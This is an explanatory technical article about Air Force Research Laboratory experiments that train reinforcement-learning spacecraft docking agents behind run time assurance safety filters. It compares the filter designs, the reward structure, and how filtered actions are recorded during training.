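# Training spacecraft docking agents with a safety filter active: the Air Force Research Laboratory experiments

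## The docking task, the learning agent and the safety filter

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the vehicle it steers. At each time step the controller proposes a command, and the filter changes or replaces it only if it would lead the vehicle to break a safety rule. Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance (RTA). Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), with partners at Vanderbilt University and the research organisation Parallax Advanced Research, have used such filters with controllers that are still learning, in simulations where one spacecraft docks with another. Their experiments bear on whether an agent that a filter keeps safe during training learns to behave safely itself or learns to depend on the filter.

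Most of the evidence comes from one experiment. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on two docking tasks and a simpler pendulum task. An ablation study removes or swaps one component of a system at a time to find out what each contributes. Here the components were the filter and its connection to the learning process. Hamilton and colleagues count an agent as dependent on the filter if, after training, it needs the filter to behave safely and succeed. The same work forms a chapter of Hamilton's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022).

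### What a safety filter does

Some aircraft already use filters of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in that case was a human, whereas the AFRL experiments use a neural network. The filter works the same way for either because it checks only the vehicle's state and the proposed command.

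A safety filter has to act before a rule is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. They distinguish the states that satisfy the rules now from the smaller set of states from which the vehicle can keep satisfying them. A filter keeps the vehicle in the smaller set. Some filters do this by handing control to a backup controller, and others by changing the command only as much as necessary.

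Hobbs and colleagues also present run time assurance as a way to raise confidence in a system's safety, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. An agent that flies safely only because the filter keeps correcting it does not justify that confidence. If the filter fails or an engineer switches it off, nothing else prevents the agent from breaking the rule, so it matters in practice whether training with the filter makes the agent depend on it.

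### How the agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the learner, or agent, receives an observation, which in the docking task is the spacecraft's position and velocity, and picks an action, here a thrust along each axis. The environment, a simulation of the two spacecraft, then moves forward one step and gives the agent a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is its total reward. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy. In these experiments the policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return.

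The training algorithm uses a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent must wait for it. For docking, Hamilton and colleagues set the factor to 0.988633 for one of their two algorithms and 0.99 for the other. At 0.988633, a reward loses half its weight about every 61 steps, and a reward of 1 that is 311 steps away counts for about 0.03. Because docking takes hundreds of steps, the bonus for succeeding has little weight at the start of an episode, and the agent depends on small rewards along the way to guide it.

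The first algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), collects a batch of experience with the current policy (10,564 steps in the docking runs), updates the network on it, then discards the batch and repeats the process with the new policy. It limits how much each round of updates can change the policy, so that one unrepresentative batch doesn't ruin it. PPO is called on-policy because it learns only from actions that its current policy chose.

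Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps the agent took under older policies. It stores past steps and trains on samples of them. SAC also rewards the policy for randomness, measured as entropy, which encourages the agent to keep trying different actions.

A safety filter changes which commands reach the spacecraft, so it also changes the experience that PPO and SAC learn from. PPO uses that experience once, while SAC may reuse it many times. Hamilton and colleagues ran every comparison with both algorithms because they expected the filter to affect them differently.

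Agents learn by trial and error, and an untrained policy acts more or less at random, which on real hardware can destroy the vehicle. Researchers have responded by shaping the reward to penalize unsafe actions and by restricting exploration to prevent them. A filter active in training belongs to the second approach. The 2022 study lets us compare the two approaches, alone and together, because some of its agents trained with a penalty for breaking the rules and no filter.

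### The spacecraft and the equations of motion

The agent must dock a 12 kg spacecraft, the deputy, with a passive one, the chief, which sits at the origin of the coordinate system. Each episode starts with the deputy at rest relative to the chief, at a random position between 100 and 150 m away. To dock, the deputy must come within 20 m of the chief at a relative speed of no more than 0.2 m/s. Entering that zone any faster counts as a crash. An episode also ends if the deputy moves more than 200 m from the chief or after 1,000 one-second steps. The study uses a three-dimensional version of the task and a two-dimensional one in which the deputy stays in the plane of the orbit.

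The deputy moves according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe how a craft drifts relative to another that is circling the Earth. The x axis points away from the Earth, the y axis along the chief's direction of travel, and the z axis out of the orbital plane. With primes for rates of change, F for thrust and m for mass, the equations are:

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + Fx/m

y″ = −2nx′ + Fy/m

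z″ = −n²z + Fz/m

The constant n is the chief's mean motion, the angle it sweeps per second. Here it is 0.001027 rad/s, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. The term 3n²x pushes the deputy farther up when it is above the chief and farther down when it is below. The two terms with 2n bend the path of a moving craft sideways, and −n²z pulls it back towards the orbital plane. The equations are linear approximations. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) lists their assumptions: the chief is on a circular orbit, the two craft are far closer to each other than to the Earth, and the deputy loses hardly any mass as it burns fuel.

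These orbital effects are weak but not negligible. At 125 m, the term 3n²x is about 0.0004 m/s², while a thrust of 1 N accelerates a 12 kg craft at 0.083 m/s², about two hundred times as much. Over five minutes, though, the orbital acceleration adds up to about 0.12 m/s, more than half the permitted docking speed, so an agent that points itself at the chief and coasts will miss or arrive at the wrong speed.

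The strength of the thrusters is unclear. Hamilton and colleagues describe the agent's action as a force but bound it at plus or minus 1 m/s², which is an acceleration. Dunlap and colleagues, whom they cite for the safety rules, bound it at plus or minus 1 N. Hamilton and colleagues' results do not fit the 1 N limit. In several groups of their PPO agents, the average episode lasted only 14 to 21 steps. Ignoring the weak orbital terms, a deputy starting from rest with 1 N along every axis would need at least 33 seconds to reach the docking zone from 100 m, by simple arithmetic, and at least 26 seconds to leave the arena from 150 m. The simulated deputy must therefore have had more thrust. Anyone rebuilding the experiment would need to settle the thrust limit, but the speed-limit arithmetic does not depend on it.

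Other researchers have since used the task. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes the flat and three-dimensional docking problems as early benchmarks in a series that later included spacecraft inspection. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) both use the flat version with the same mass and n. The 2026 paper uses a starting circle 130 m from the dock.

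### The speed limit

The rule that the filter enforces is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 2n × distance

With n = 0.001027 rad/s, the speed limit rises by 0.002054 m/s for each metre of distance. The table gives the limit at several distances and the time a deputy would need to reach the 20 m zone if it flew in a straight line, always at the limit. Both columns are calculated from the study's formula and do not appear in the study itself.

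| Distance from the chief | Speed limit | Shortest lawful time to 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.51 m/s | 363 s |
| 125 m | 0.46 m/s | 311 s |
| 100 m | 0.41 m/s | 253 s |
| 50 m | 0.30 m/s | 111 s |
| 20 m | 0.24 m/s | 0 s |

The times are the sum of the seconds spent on each metre. At distance d the deputy closes at 0.2 + 2nd, so the trip from 125 m to 20 m takes (1/2n) × ln(0.4568/0.2411), or about 311 seconds, which is 311 simulation steps. This is a lower bound because the standing start makes the trip longer, as does any detour.

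Episode lengths in the study's tables can therefore show whether agents broke the speed limit. The middle of the starting range is 125 m, so agents that dock in an average of much less than 311 steps must have broken the limit, whatever their success rate. For a single docking, the threshold is 253 steps, because the deputy may have started at 100 m. A short average is weaker evidence when agents rarely dock, because a deputy that starts at 150 m and heads the wrong way can leave the arena in about 90 steps without breaking the limit. An average below 90 steps is again strong evidence of speeding.

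The slope of 2n has a physical basis. A craft near the chief can coast around it on a closed ellipse without using fuel. The equations in Dunlap and colleagues' paper show that, on such an ellipse in the orbital plane, the ratio of speed to distance is at most 2n, reached at the closest point. A deputy coasting on one of these ellipses therefore never breaks the limit. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, confirm that they chose the values for their relation to these natural trajectories. Dunlap and colleagues used a looser slope of 4n.

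The deputy needs little thrust to stay within the speed limit. If it approaches from 125 m at the limit, it has to slow down by at most about 0.001 m/s every second, roughly a ninetieth of what 1 N of thrust can achieve. The problem of the car and the wall therefore rarely arises, because a deputy that is within the limit can nearly always stay within it.

The study also limits speed along each axis to 10 m/s. A deputy that obeys the distance-dependent limit can never break this second rule, because the episode ends at 200 m, where the distance-dependent limit is only 0.61 m/s. That limit would not reach 10 m/s until the deputy was about 4.8 km away.

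### The gap between lawful speed and docking speed

The speed limit at the edge of the docking zone, at 20 m, is 0.24 m/s, but a successful docking requires 0.2 m/s or less. An agent travelling at the limit therefore arrives about 0.04 m/s too fast, and the simulation counts a crash. The filter does not prevent this, because the agent has broken no safety rule. Braking with 1 N for half a second would be enough, but the agent has to learn to do so from the reward.

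Conversely, an agent can approach at several times the speed limit, brake hard at the last moment and dock at 0.19 m/s. The study counts that episode as a success. Success rate and safety therefore have to be measured separately in this task.

AFRL's later version of the task removes the gap. In 2024 Hamilton and colleagues shrank the docking zone to 10 m and measured the distance in the speed limit from the edge of that zone instead of from the chief. The limit at the edge is 0.2 m/s, so an agent that obeys the rule all the way in also docks.

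### The reward

Hamilton and colleagues (2022) built the reward for both docking tasks from the following parts.

| What happens | Reward | When it counts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Docks: within 20 m at 0.2 m/s or less | +1 | always |
| Crashes: within 20 m at more than 0.2 m/s | −1 | always |
| Goes beyond 200 m | −1 | always |
| Exceeds the maximum time or control use | −1 | always |
| Moves closer to the chief | +0.0125 per metre | always, on every step |
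| Filter steps in | −0.001 per step | only in set-ups with a penalty |
| Exceeds the speed limit | −0.1 − 0.1 × (speed − limit) per step | only in set-ups with a penalty |

The agent loses 0.0125 of reward for each metre it moves away, so it cannot collect the approach reward twice by going back and forth. The penalty for one step over the speed limit cancels the reward for at least eight metres of approach.

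In the last row, the published table writes the limit as "v_max", a symbol that elsewhere in the paper stands for 10 m/s. Here it appears to mean the distance-dependent limit. This is inferred from the published returns, which no other reading seems to fit. With a value of 10 m/s, the formula would give a deputy that was speeding at 0.5 m/s a bonus of 0.85 per step. In one group, PPO agents that trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 132 steps over the limit per test episode and a return of −19.6. The other parts of the reward can contribute only between about −2.3 and +2.6 to that return, which leaves a deduction of 0.13 to 0.17 for each step over the limit. The formula gives that deduction for a deputy exceeding the distance-dependent limit by 0.3 to 0.7 m/s.

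In training, the two penalties apply only to agents whose set-up includes them. In testing, Hamilton and colleagues computed every agent's return with all parts of the reward, including those left out of its training. An agent trained without a speed penalty can therefore score very badly on a return it was not trained to optimise.

Some reference values, calculated from the table, help in interpreting the returns. A clean docking from 125 m earns 105 × 0.0125 for the approach plus 1 for the docking, or about 2.3. The same docking earns 2.0 from 100 m and 2.6 from 150 m. The best groups in the study average a little above 2, close to what a nearly perfect agent would get. An agent that stops just outside the docking zone and waits until time runs out ends with about 0.3, as does one that obeys the speed limit but enters the zone slightly too fast. A deputy that leaves the arena without speeding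 scores no lower than about −2.3, or −3.3 if the filter also intervenes on every possible step. Returns of −20 or −40, which are common in the tables, come from the speed penalty.

These reward values differ from those in the published benchmark. Hamilton and colleagues got them from the environment's designers during early development. The designers had chosen the values with PPO in mind, which the authors give as part of the reason SAC struggled to dock at all.

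## Four safety filters and how each one intervenes

Hamilton and colleagues tested four safety filters on the docking tasks. Explicit filters test each command with a formula written in advance, while implicit filters test it by simulating a backup controller forward in time. If a command fails the test, a simplex filter hands control to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) adjusts the command. Combining the two tests with the two responses gives explicit simplex, implicit simplex, explicit ASIF and implicit ASIF.

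### The admissible set and the safe set

For each safety rule, engineers write a function of the state that is zero or positive as long as the vehicle obeys the rule. For the docking speed limit, this function, φ, is the limit minus the deputy's speed, in metres per second. The admissible set consists of the states in which every such function is at least zero.

Like the car two feet from the wall, a vehicle can be in the admissible set but already unable to avoid leaving it. In the pendulum task from the same study, the agent applies a torque of at most 15 units to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and it picks a new torque every 0.05 seconds. Suppose the pendulum is 0.8 radians from upright and swinging outwards at 5 radians per second. By the study's equations, even with full opposing torque it reaches 0.96 radians after one step and 1.05 after two, so no command could have kept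 it within the limit.

The smaller set that a filter enforces is the control-invariant safe set. Hobbs and colleagues define it as a set in which every state has some command within the actuators' limits that keeps the vehicle in the set. Hamilton and colleagues print a weaker definition, which requires only that some command lead to an admissible next state. Taken literally, this would mean that the pendulum above is safe, because the pendulum can still take one more admissible step. Their implicit filters simulate many steps ahead, so the error seems to be only in the printed definition.

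For docking, the two sets are the same. Dunlap and colleagues considered a deputy at the speed limit and the greatest permitted distance, with the orbital terms working against it as strongly as possible. They derived the thrust it would need to slow down as fast as the limit falls. With the ablation study's slope of 2n and 200 m arena, their formula gives a required acceleration of about 0.0031 m/s². The published inequality compares this acceleration with a force, so the thrust must first be divided by the mass. A thrust of 1 N provides more than 25 times that acceleration. Every admissible state is therefore safe, and an explicit filter can use φ as its formula for the safe set, conventionally written h.

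### Explicit simplex

At each time step, an explicit simplex filter takes in the state and the agent's command. It computes the state that the command would produce one step later and evaluates h there. The switching rule is:

u_act = u_agent, if the predicted next state is in the safe set

u_act = u_backup, otherwise

Here u_act is the command sent to the thrusters. The filter runs the same test again at the next step, so the agent regains control as soon as it proposes a safe action.

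Hamilton and colleagues give a backup controller only for the pendulum. For docking, Dunlap and colleagues describe one that computes the thrust needed to bring h to exactly zero, which puts the deputy at the speed limit. If the deputy would break several rules at once, the filter computes its response to the speed limit last so that it takes priority.

Suppose the deputy is 50 m from the chief and closing at 0.20 m/s along the chief's direction of travel. Each second, the agent commands 1 N towards the chief, which is full thrust in Dunlap and colleagues' version of the task. The speed limit at 50 m is 0.303 m/s, so the margin is 0.103 m/s.

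In the first second, the command would raise the speed to 0.283 m/s, which is under the limit, so the filter passes it unchanged. In the next second, the same command would raise the speed to 0.367 m/s, above the limit of 0.302 m/s. The filter instead sends the backup command, a push of about 0.22 N, which brings the deputy exactly to the limit. From then on, the limit falls by about 0.0006 m/s every second, and the backup needs less than 0.01 N of braking to match it. The deputy stays at the limit for as long as the agent keeps pushing.

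Dunlap and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulation. They started the deputy 9.85 km from the chief under an aggressive controller that did not account for the limits, and the explicit simplex filter held the deputy at the boundary of the safe set.

### Implicit simplex

An implicit simplex filter takes in the same state and command but needs no formula for the safe set. It simulates the agent's command for one step, then the backup controller from there. If no simulated state breaks a safety rule, the filter passes the agent's command through. Otherwise, it sends the backup command.

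A simulation covers a limited time, and a vehicle that is safe for five seconds may not be safe for six. Hobbs and colleagues therefore also require the simulated path to end in a backup set, a small set of states where the vehicle is known to stay safe indefinitely. For a car, that could be standing still in a clear spot. For docking, Dunlap and colleagues use the closed, fuel-free ellipses around the chief, and they simulated 5 seconds ahead. Their backup controller steers to the nearest point on one of these ellipses and then follows it. It is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that balances tracking error against control effort. The ellipses also serve as parking orbits if something goes wrong, which makes this backup more useful in an emergency than one that only keeps the vehicle within the speed limit.

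The safe set of an implicit filter depends on how good its backup controller is. The pendulum's backup controller applies a torque proportional to the angle, −(32/π)θ, and the filter simulates it for up to 100 steps. If the pendulum is at 0.8 radians and swinging outwards at 3 radians per second, full torque would stop it at about 0.86 radians. The backup controller applies only about 8 of a maximum 15 units of torque at that angle, and the pendulum passes the 1-radian limit on the third step. The filter therefore treats the state as unsafe, although a stronger controller could recover from it.

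In the docking example, the implicit simplex filter also passes the agent's first push and rejects its second, but its backup brakes instead of holding the speed at the limit. It brakes because a deputy coasting on the ellipse through that position would move at about 0.026 m/s, at right angles to the line to the chief. If the backup brakes at full thrust, the speed drops back to 0.20 m/s and the filter allows the agent's next push. The filter then switches between agent and backup every second.

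Dunlap and colleagues observed chattering, or rapid switching between the primary and backup controllers, with their implicit simplex filter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators. One remedy they give is to keep the backup in control until a release condition is met, as the F-16's ground collision avoidance system does.

The ablation study's tables fit this account. Their "Correction" column appears to record the average size of the change to the command. On the two-dimensional task, for PPO agents trained with neither filter nor penalty, the average correction was 0.85 with explicit simplex and 2.54 with implicit simplex. Reversing full thrust is a change of 2 on one axis and 2.8 on two, which is the largest change possible if both commands are within the limits.

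### Explicit ASIF

An explicit ASIF needs no backup controller. At every step it solves a quadratic program, which is an optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise and linear constraints:

u_act = the command u that minimises ‖u_agent − u‖²

subject to BC(s, u) ≥ 0 for every safety rule

BC is the barrier constraint. For a safe set with formula h, it is:

BC(s, u) = ∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) + α(h(s))

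Here f(s) describes how the state would change with the thrusters off, and g(s)u adds the effect of the thrust. Multiplying their sum by the gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the margin h changes. The last term, α, is an increasing function that equals zero when the margin is zero. At the edge of the safe set, the constraint therefore rules out any command that would shrink the margin. This is Nagumo's condition, published in 1942. Away from the edge, the margin may shrink, but no faster than α(h). Engineers add α because the edge has no thickness, and a vehicle that moves in steps would jump over it.

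Equation 5 of the paper by Hamilton and colleagues writes this program with u_b as its variable. The sentence below the equation makes clear that u_b here stands for any candidate command, but elsewhere in the paper it is the backup controller's command. A reader could therefore mistake the equation for the distance between the agent's command and the backup's, which would leave nothing to minimise because u_b would be fixed. The papers by Dunlap and colleagues and by Hobbs and colleagues use u instead.

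For the docking speed limit, leaving out the small orbital terms, the barrier constraint comes down to:

acceleration along the direction of flight ≤ α(margin) − 2n × closing speed

If the agent's command satisfies this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. If not, the filter subtracts just enough thrust along the direction of flight to satisfy it and leaves any sideways thrust alone, provided the thrusters can deliver the result.

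The function α determines how early the filter acts. Neither docking paper gives the α it used, so α(h) = 0.1h serves here as an illustration. It lets the margin shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per second. In the example, the deputy is at 50 m with a margin of 0.103 m/s. The constraint allows an acceleration of at most 0.0099 m/s², so the filter cuts the agent's 1 N to 0.12 N in the first second, when both simplex filters let the full 1 N through. The margin then shrinks to about 0.04 m/s after ten seconds and to less than 0.01 m/s after thirty, but it never reaches zero.

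With α(h) = h, the filter would let the first push through. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between responding gradually, starting well inside the safe set, and responding abruptly near its edge.

An ASIF makes the smallest change that satisfies its constraint at each step, but this does not guarantee small changes overall. Explicit ASIF corrected agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty by 0.98 on average, slightly more than the 0.85 for explicit simplex. Both filters have to remove most of the thrust from an agent that keeps pushing at the limit.

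The method also requires the thrust to directly affect the rate of change of h, as it does for a speed limit. With a limit on position alone, like the pendulum's limit on its angle, the torque doesn't appear in that rate of change, so the constraint can't restrict the command. Hobbs and colleagues point to extensions that handle such rules.

### Implicit ASIF

An implicit ASIF combines the forward simulation with the quadratic program. It simulates the backup controller from the current state and selects a series of points along the path. For each point, it computes a sensitivity matrix, which describes how far a small change in the current state would shift that point. It uses the points and matrices to build one barrier constraint for each rule at each point, which limits how quickly the agent's command may use up the margin there. The quadratic program then finds the command closest to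 the agent's that satisfies all the constraints.

The AFRL papers use slightly different formulas. The 2021 version subtracts the motion the backup controller would have produced. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) omits this subtraction in its version for a spacecraft inspection task. In the 2024 version, the constraint for the present moment is the same as the explicit one when the safe and admissible sets coincide. An implicit ASIF of this kind with the same α would therefore cut the 1 N push in the example to 0.12 N or less. In the 2021 docking simulation, the paths under implicit and explicit ASIF were visually identical.

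In the three-dimensional runs of the 2022 study, the implicit ASIF intervened on practically every step, which points to a fault in how it worked in those runs rather than in its general design.

### Computation time

Dunlap and colleagues timed their four docking filters over 100 simulations each. Explicit simplex was the fastest. Explicit ASIF took 3.25 times as long, implicit simplex 11.31 times and implicit ASIF 13.33 times. The implicit filters simulate the backup controller, which adds about ten times the run time of explicit simplex, whether the filter uses simplex or ASIF. Solving the quadratic program for ASIF adds only about two times the run time of explicit simplex. These backup simulations covered 5 seconds, and longer ones would widen the gap between the implicit and explicit filters.

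A filter's speed matters more in training than in flight. A PPO agent in the docking study trains for about 1.06 million steps, and the filter runs on each of them. Dunlap and colleagues recommend simplex filters for simulations that have to run faster than real time, and ASIF for physical tests and operations, where its smoother response justifies the extra computation. ASIF also seems fast enough to run on board a spacecraft. The 2024 paper reports that a neural-network controller and an explicit ASIF together can produce a command in under 20 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, while the docking task allows one second.

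The barrier constraint limits the rate of change of h at an instant, but the simulated thrusters hold each command for a full one-second step. The 2024 paper describes a discrete ASIF that instead limits the change in h over the whole step. Its constraints are often nonlinear, so it needs a slower and less reliable solver.

### What each filter does to exploration

An agent learns from differences between the outcomes of its actions, and a filter removes some of those differences. In the first second of the example, the illustrative ASIF reduces every push between 0.12 N and 1 N to 0.12 N, so the deputy moves the same way whether the agent tries 0.2, 0.5 or 1 N. Under either simplex filter, these three pushes produce three different speeds.

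Simplex also turns different commands into the same push, but only near the safety limit. During the second second, explicit simplex replaces every push above 0.22 N with a push of 0.22 N. By then the agent has approached the limit without the filter slowing it, whereas under ASIF it gets there only after many seconds of trimmed commands.

Hamilton and colleagues argue that explicit simplex gave the best learning curves in their study because a filter that waits until the last moment leaves more of the exploring to the agent and produces more distinct samples, while ASIF produces more duplicates. The argument is plausible, but they inferred it from the learning curves and did not count distinct samples. It also depends on α, because an ASIF with a steep α would act almost as late as a simplex filter. The study therefore compares simplex filters with ASIFs as the researchers had tuned them.

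### Why many interventions need not mean an unsafe agent

Because ASIF acts early, it also changes commands that would not have broken any rule. A deputy starting from rest at 125 m is far below the speed limit, yet the illustrative ASIF would allow it only 0.55 N towards the chief.

The ablation study shows how large this effect can be. For each docking set-up, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten PPO agents without a filter but with a penalty for speeding. They then tested the agents with the filter on, counting interventions, and with it off, counting violations. The table gives the averages per episode.

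| Filter in the test | 2D: interventions, filter on | 2D: violations, filter off | 3D: interventions, filter on | 3D: violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Implicit simplex | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Explicit ASIF | 135.3 | 1.2 | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| Implicit ASIF | 138.2 | 1.0 | 723.6 | 1.3 |

On the two-dimensional task, explicit ASIF changed the agents' commands on about 135 steps of an episode averaging 794 steps, or roughly one in six. With the filter off, the same agents broke the speed limit on about one step in an episode of 771. The interventions made almost no difference to the agents' average return, which was 1.69 with the filter and 1.71 without it.

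The simplex intervention counts are much closer to the number of violations, though they do not match exactly. On the three-dimensional task, neither simplex filter intervened at a notable rate, yet the agents broke the limit about 0.9 times per episode without a filter. The filter's test and the violation count must differ slightly in that set-up, perhaps in how they treat a deputy right at the limit.

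Hobbs and colleagues propose comparing filters by running each with the same controller and counting interventions, where a higher count means a more conservative filter. The count can be very misleading when used to compare controllers behind the same ASIF. In the two-dimensional study, agents trained with explicit ASIF and a penalty triggered the filter on 199 steps per episode, not many more than the 135 above. With the filter off, they broke the speed limit on 153 steps per episode, compared with about one for the agents with 135 interventions.

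## Five ways to connect the filter to the learning algorithm

When a safety filter intervenes, the thrusters carry out a different command from the one the agent chose. The learning algorithm records only one command and one reward for each time step, so anyone who trains an agent behind a filter has to choose which command to store and whether to lower the reward when the filter intervenes. Hamilton and colleagues trained agents under five configurations, two without a filter and three with one.

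### What SAC and PPO store

At each step, SAC stores the observation o, the command u, the reward r and the next observation o′. It uses these records to train a critic, a second neural network that estimates the return an agent can expect after observing o and giving command u. SAC then adjusts the policy towards commands for which the critic estimates a high return. Old records remain useful because the effect of a thrust on the spacecraft does not depend on which policy chose it.

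PPO stores o, u and r, along with v, the critic's estimate of the return from a state, and log p(u), the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to u. Because the critic rates states, not commands, PPO evaluates a command by its advantage, which is the difference between the rewards that followed and the critic's estimate. PPO makes commands with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It uses log p(u) to measure how much the probability of u has changed. Once that probability has changed by more than 20 per cent, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the objective for that record. This procedure assumes that u was drawn from the policy.

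The five configurations store the following records, where u_agent is the agent's command, u_act is the command sent to the thrusters, and p is a penalty (a negative number).

| Configuration | SAC record | PPO record |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | o, u_agent, r, o′ | o, u_agent, r, v, log p(u_agent) |
| No filter with violation penalty | the same, with r + p on a violation | the same, with r + p on a violation |
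| Filter without penalty | o, u_agent, r, o′ | o, u_agent, r, v, log p(u_agent) |
| Filter with penalty | the same, with r + p on an intervention | the same, with r + p on an intervention |
| Filter with corrected action | o, u_act, r, o′ | o, u_act, r, v, log p(u_act) |

### One filtered step in five records

The second step of the explicit simplex example shows how these records differ. In that step, the filter cut a 1 N push to 0.22 N to hold the deputy at the speed limit. In the study's equations, the deputy moves throughout the step at its starting speed of 0.283 m/s, so it covers 0.283 m under either command, and the approach reward is 0.0125 × 0.283, or about 0.0035. The other entries follow from the study's reward formulas.

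| Configuration | Thrust applied | Command stored | Reward stored | Speed after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 N | 1 N | 0.0035 | 0.367 m/s |
| No filter with violation penalty | 1 N | 1 N | −0.103 | 0.367 m/s |
| Filter without penalty | 0.22 N | 1 N | 0.0035 | 0.302 m/s |
| Filter with penalty | 0.22 N | 1 N | 0.0025 | 0.302 m/s |
| Filter with corrected action | 0.22 N | 0.22 N | 0.0035 | 0.302 m/s |

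With no filter and no penalty, an agent that breaks the rule gets the same reward for that step as if it had obeyed, and the extra speed lets it collect approach reward faster on later steps. Adding the violation penalty makes the step a clear loss.

With a filter and no penalty, the record has the same form as it would without a filter, so it doesn't mark when the filter intervened. The agent can find only that a 1 N push had less effect near the speed limit than elsewhere, as if the spacecraft responded differently there.

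The filter-with-penalty configuration subtracts 0.001 from the reward when the filter rejects a command, so that the agent can distinguish rejected commands from accepted ones. The reward table also lists the speeding penalty for this configuration, so the total deduction is larger on any step where the simulation counts the filtered deputy as speeding.

Recording the corrected action shows the agent which command the filter chose. Hamilton and colleagues wanted this to help the agent identify the right command near the limit, rather than punish it for the wrong one. The record is physically accurate, since a push of 0.22 N did produce a speed of 0.302 m/s, but it omits the 1 N that the agent requested.

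*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that guarantee safety during training, distinguishes nearly the same options: a naive record, a record with a penalty for the change to the action, a record with the safe action, and a combination of the last two.

### A sixth configuration: neural simplex

Hamilton and colleagues describe a sixth configuration, the neural simplex architecture, but leave it for future work. Its inventors used it to retrain a controller that had already learned its task, but Hamilton and colleagues think it would also work for training from scratch.

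When the filter intervenes, neural simplex stores two records. The first holds the backup controller's command with the actual reward and next observation. The second holds the agent's rejected command with estimates of the reward and next observation it would have produced. In the example, the second record would pair the 1 N push with a speed of 0.367 m/s, although the deputy never reached that speed. An implicit filter already simulates the agent's command to test it, so it can supply the estimates with little extra computation.

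The agent could then learn the consequences of an unsafe command without executing it, though the accuracy of what it learns would depend on the simulation used for the estimate. Hamilton and colleagues add that the method currently works only with off-policy algorithms. SAC can learn from a single estimated step because each of its training records needs only one next observation. PPO evaluates a command using the sequence of rewards that follows it, which a single estimated step doesn't provide. The backup's command also isn't sampled from PPO's policy.

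### Unsafe commands that earn the same reward

The filter in the example turns every push above 0.22 N into the same push, so choosing 0.3 N or 1 N earns the same reward and has the same later effects. If the filter adds no penalty, the agent has no evidence that either choice was wrong, or that 1 N was further off than 0.3 N. In reinforcement learning, the problem of working out which action deserves credit for a result is called the credit-assignment problem. A filter makes it harder because many actions lead to the same result.

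Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing and analyse it for filters that pick the nearest safe command, as an ASIF does. If the safe commands form a convex set, the filter maps all unsafe commands that lie straight out from the same boundary point to that point. For the docking speed limit, "straight out" is the direction of flight. An ASIF therefore trims two commands with the same sideways thrust but different excessive forward thrusts to the same command, while commands with different sideways thrusts stay distinct.

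A simplex filter destroys more information each time it steps in, because its backup command depends only on the state. All commands rejected in a given state therefore have the same outcome, whatever their sideways thrust. But simplex filters step in later, so it is not obvious which kind of filter destroys more information over a whole training run.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate critic, which they call a flat-lining critic, would be flat across such a group of commands. An algorithm that improves its policy by following the critic's slope, as SAC does, then has no slope to follow in the one direction that leads back to safety. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, they trained a critic for a single fixed state and updated a policy against it 50 times. The policy reached the best safe command without a filter, but with the filter it stopped at an unsafe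 command, and the filtered version of that command was not the best one available.

Aliasing also affects PPO, even though PPO doesn't follow the critic's slope. All the commands in a group have the same true advantage, so PPO will make them all more likely or all less likely, without favoring any of them.

The effect is weaker in practice than in the proof. A real critic is an imperfect neural network that smooths over abrupt changes in value, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that its errors may leave a usable gradient where a perfect critic would have none.

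A penalty restores some of the missing information, and how much depends on its form. Markgraf and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the agent's command and the safe one. The docking penalty is 0.001 for every intervention, so it distinguishes safe commands from unsafe ones but is the same for unsafe commands of 0.3 N and 1 N.

### The filter as part of the environment or part of the policy

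The filter can be treated consistently as part of either the environment or the policy, and the two views lead to different algorithms. If it is part of the environment, the agent's action is the command it chose, and the filter affects the result of that command, as orbital drift does. If the policy is the neural network and the filter together, the action is the command that reaches the thrusters.

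The two filtered configurations that store the agent's own command follow the environment view. Markgraf and colleagues note the advantage of this view: the learning algorithm needs no changes and keeps any theoretical guarantees it had. The policy view needs more care, because training has to account for how the filter's output changes with the network's output.

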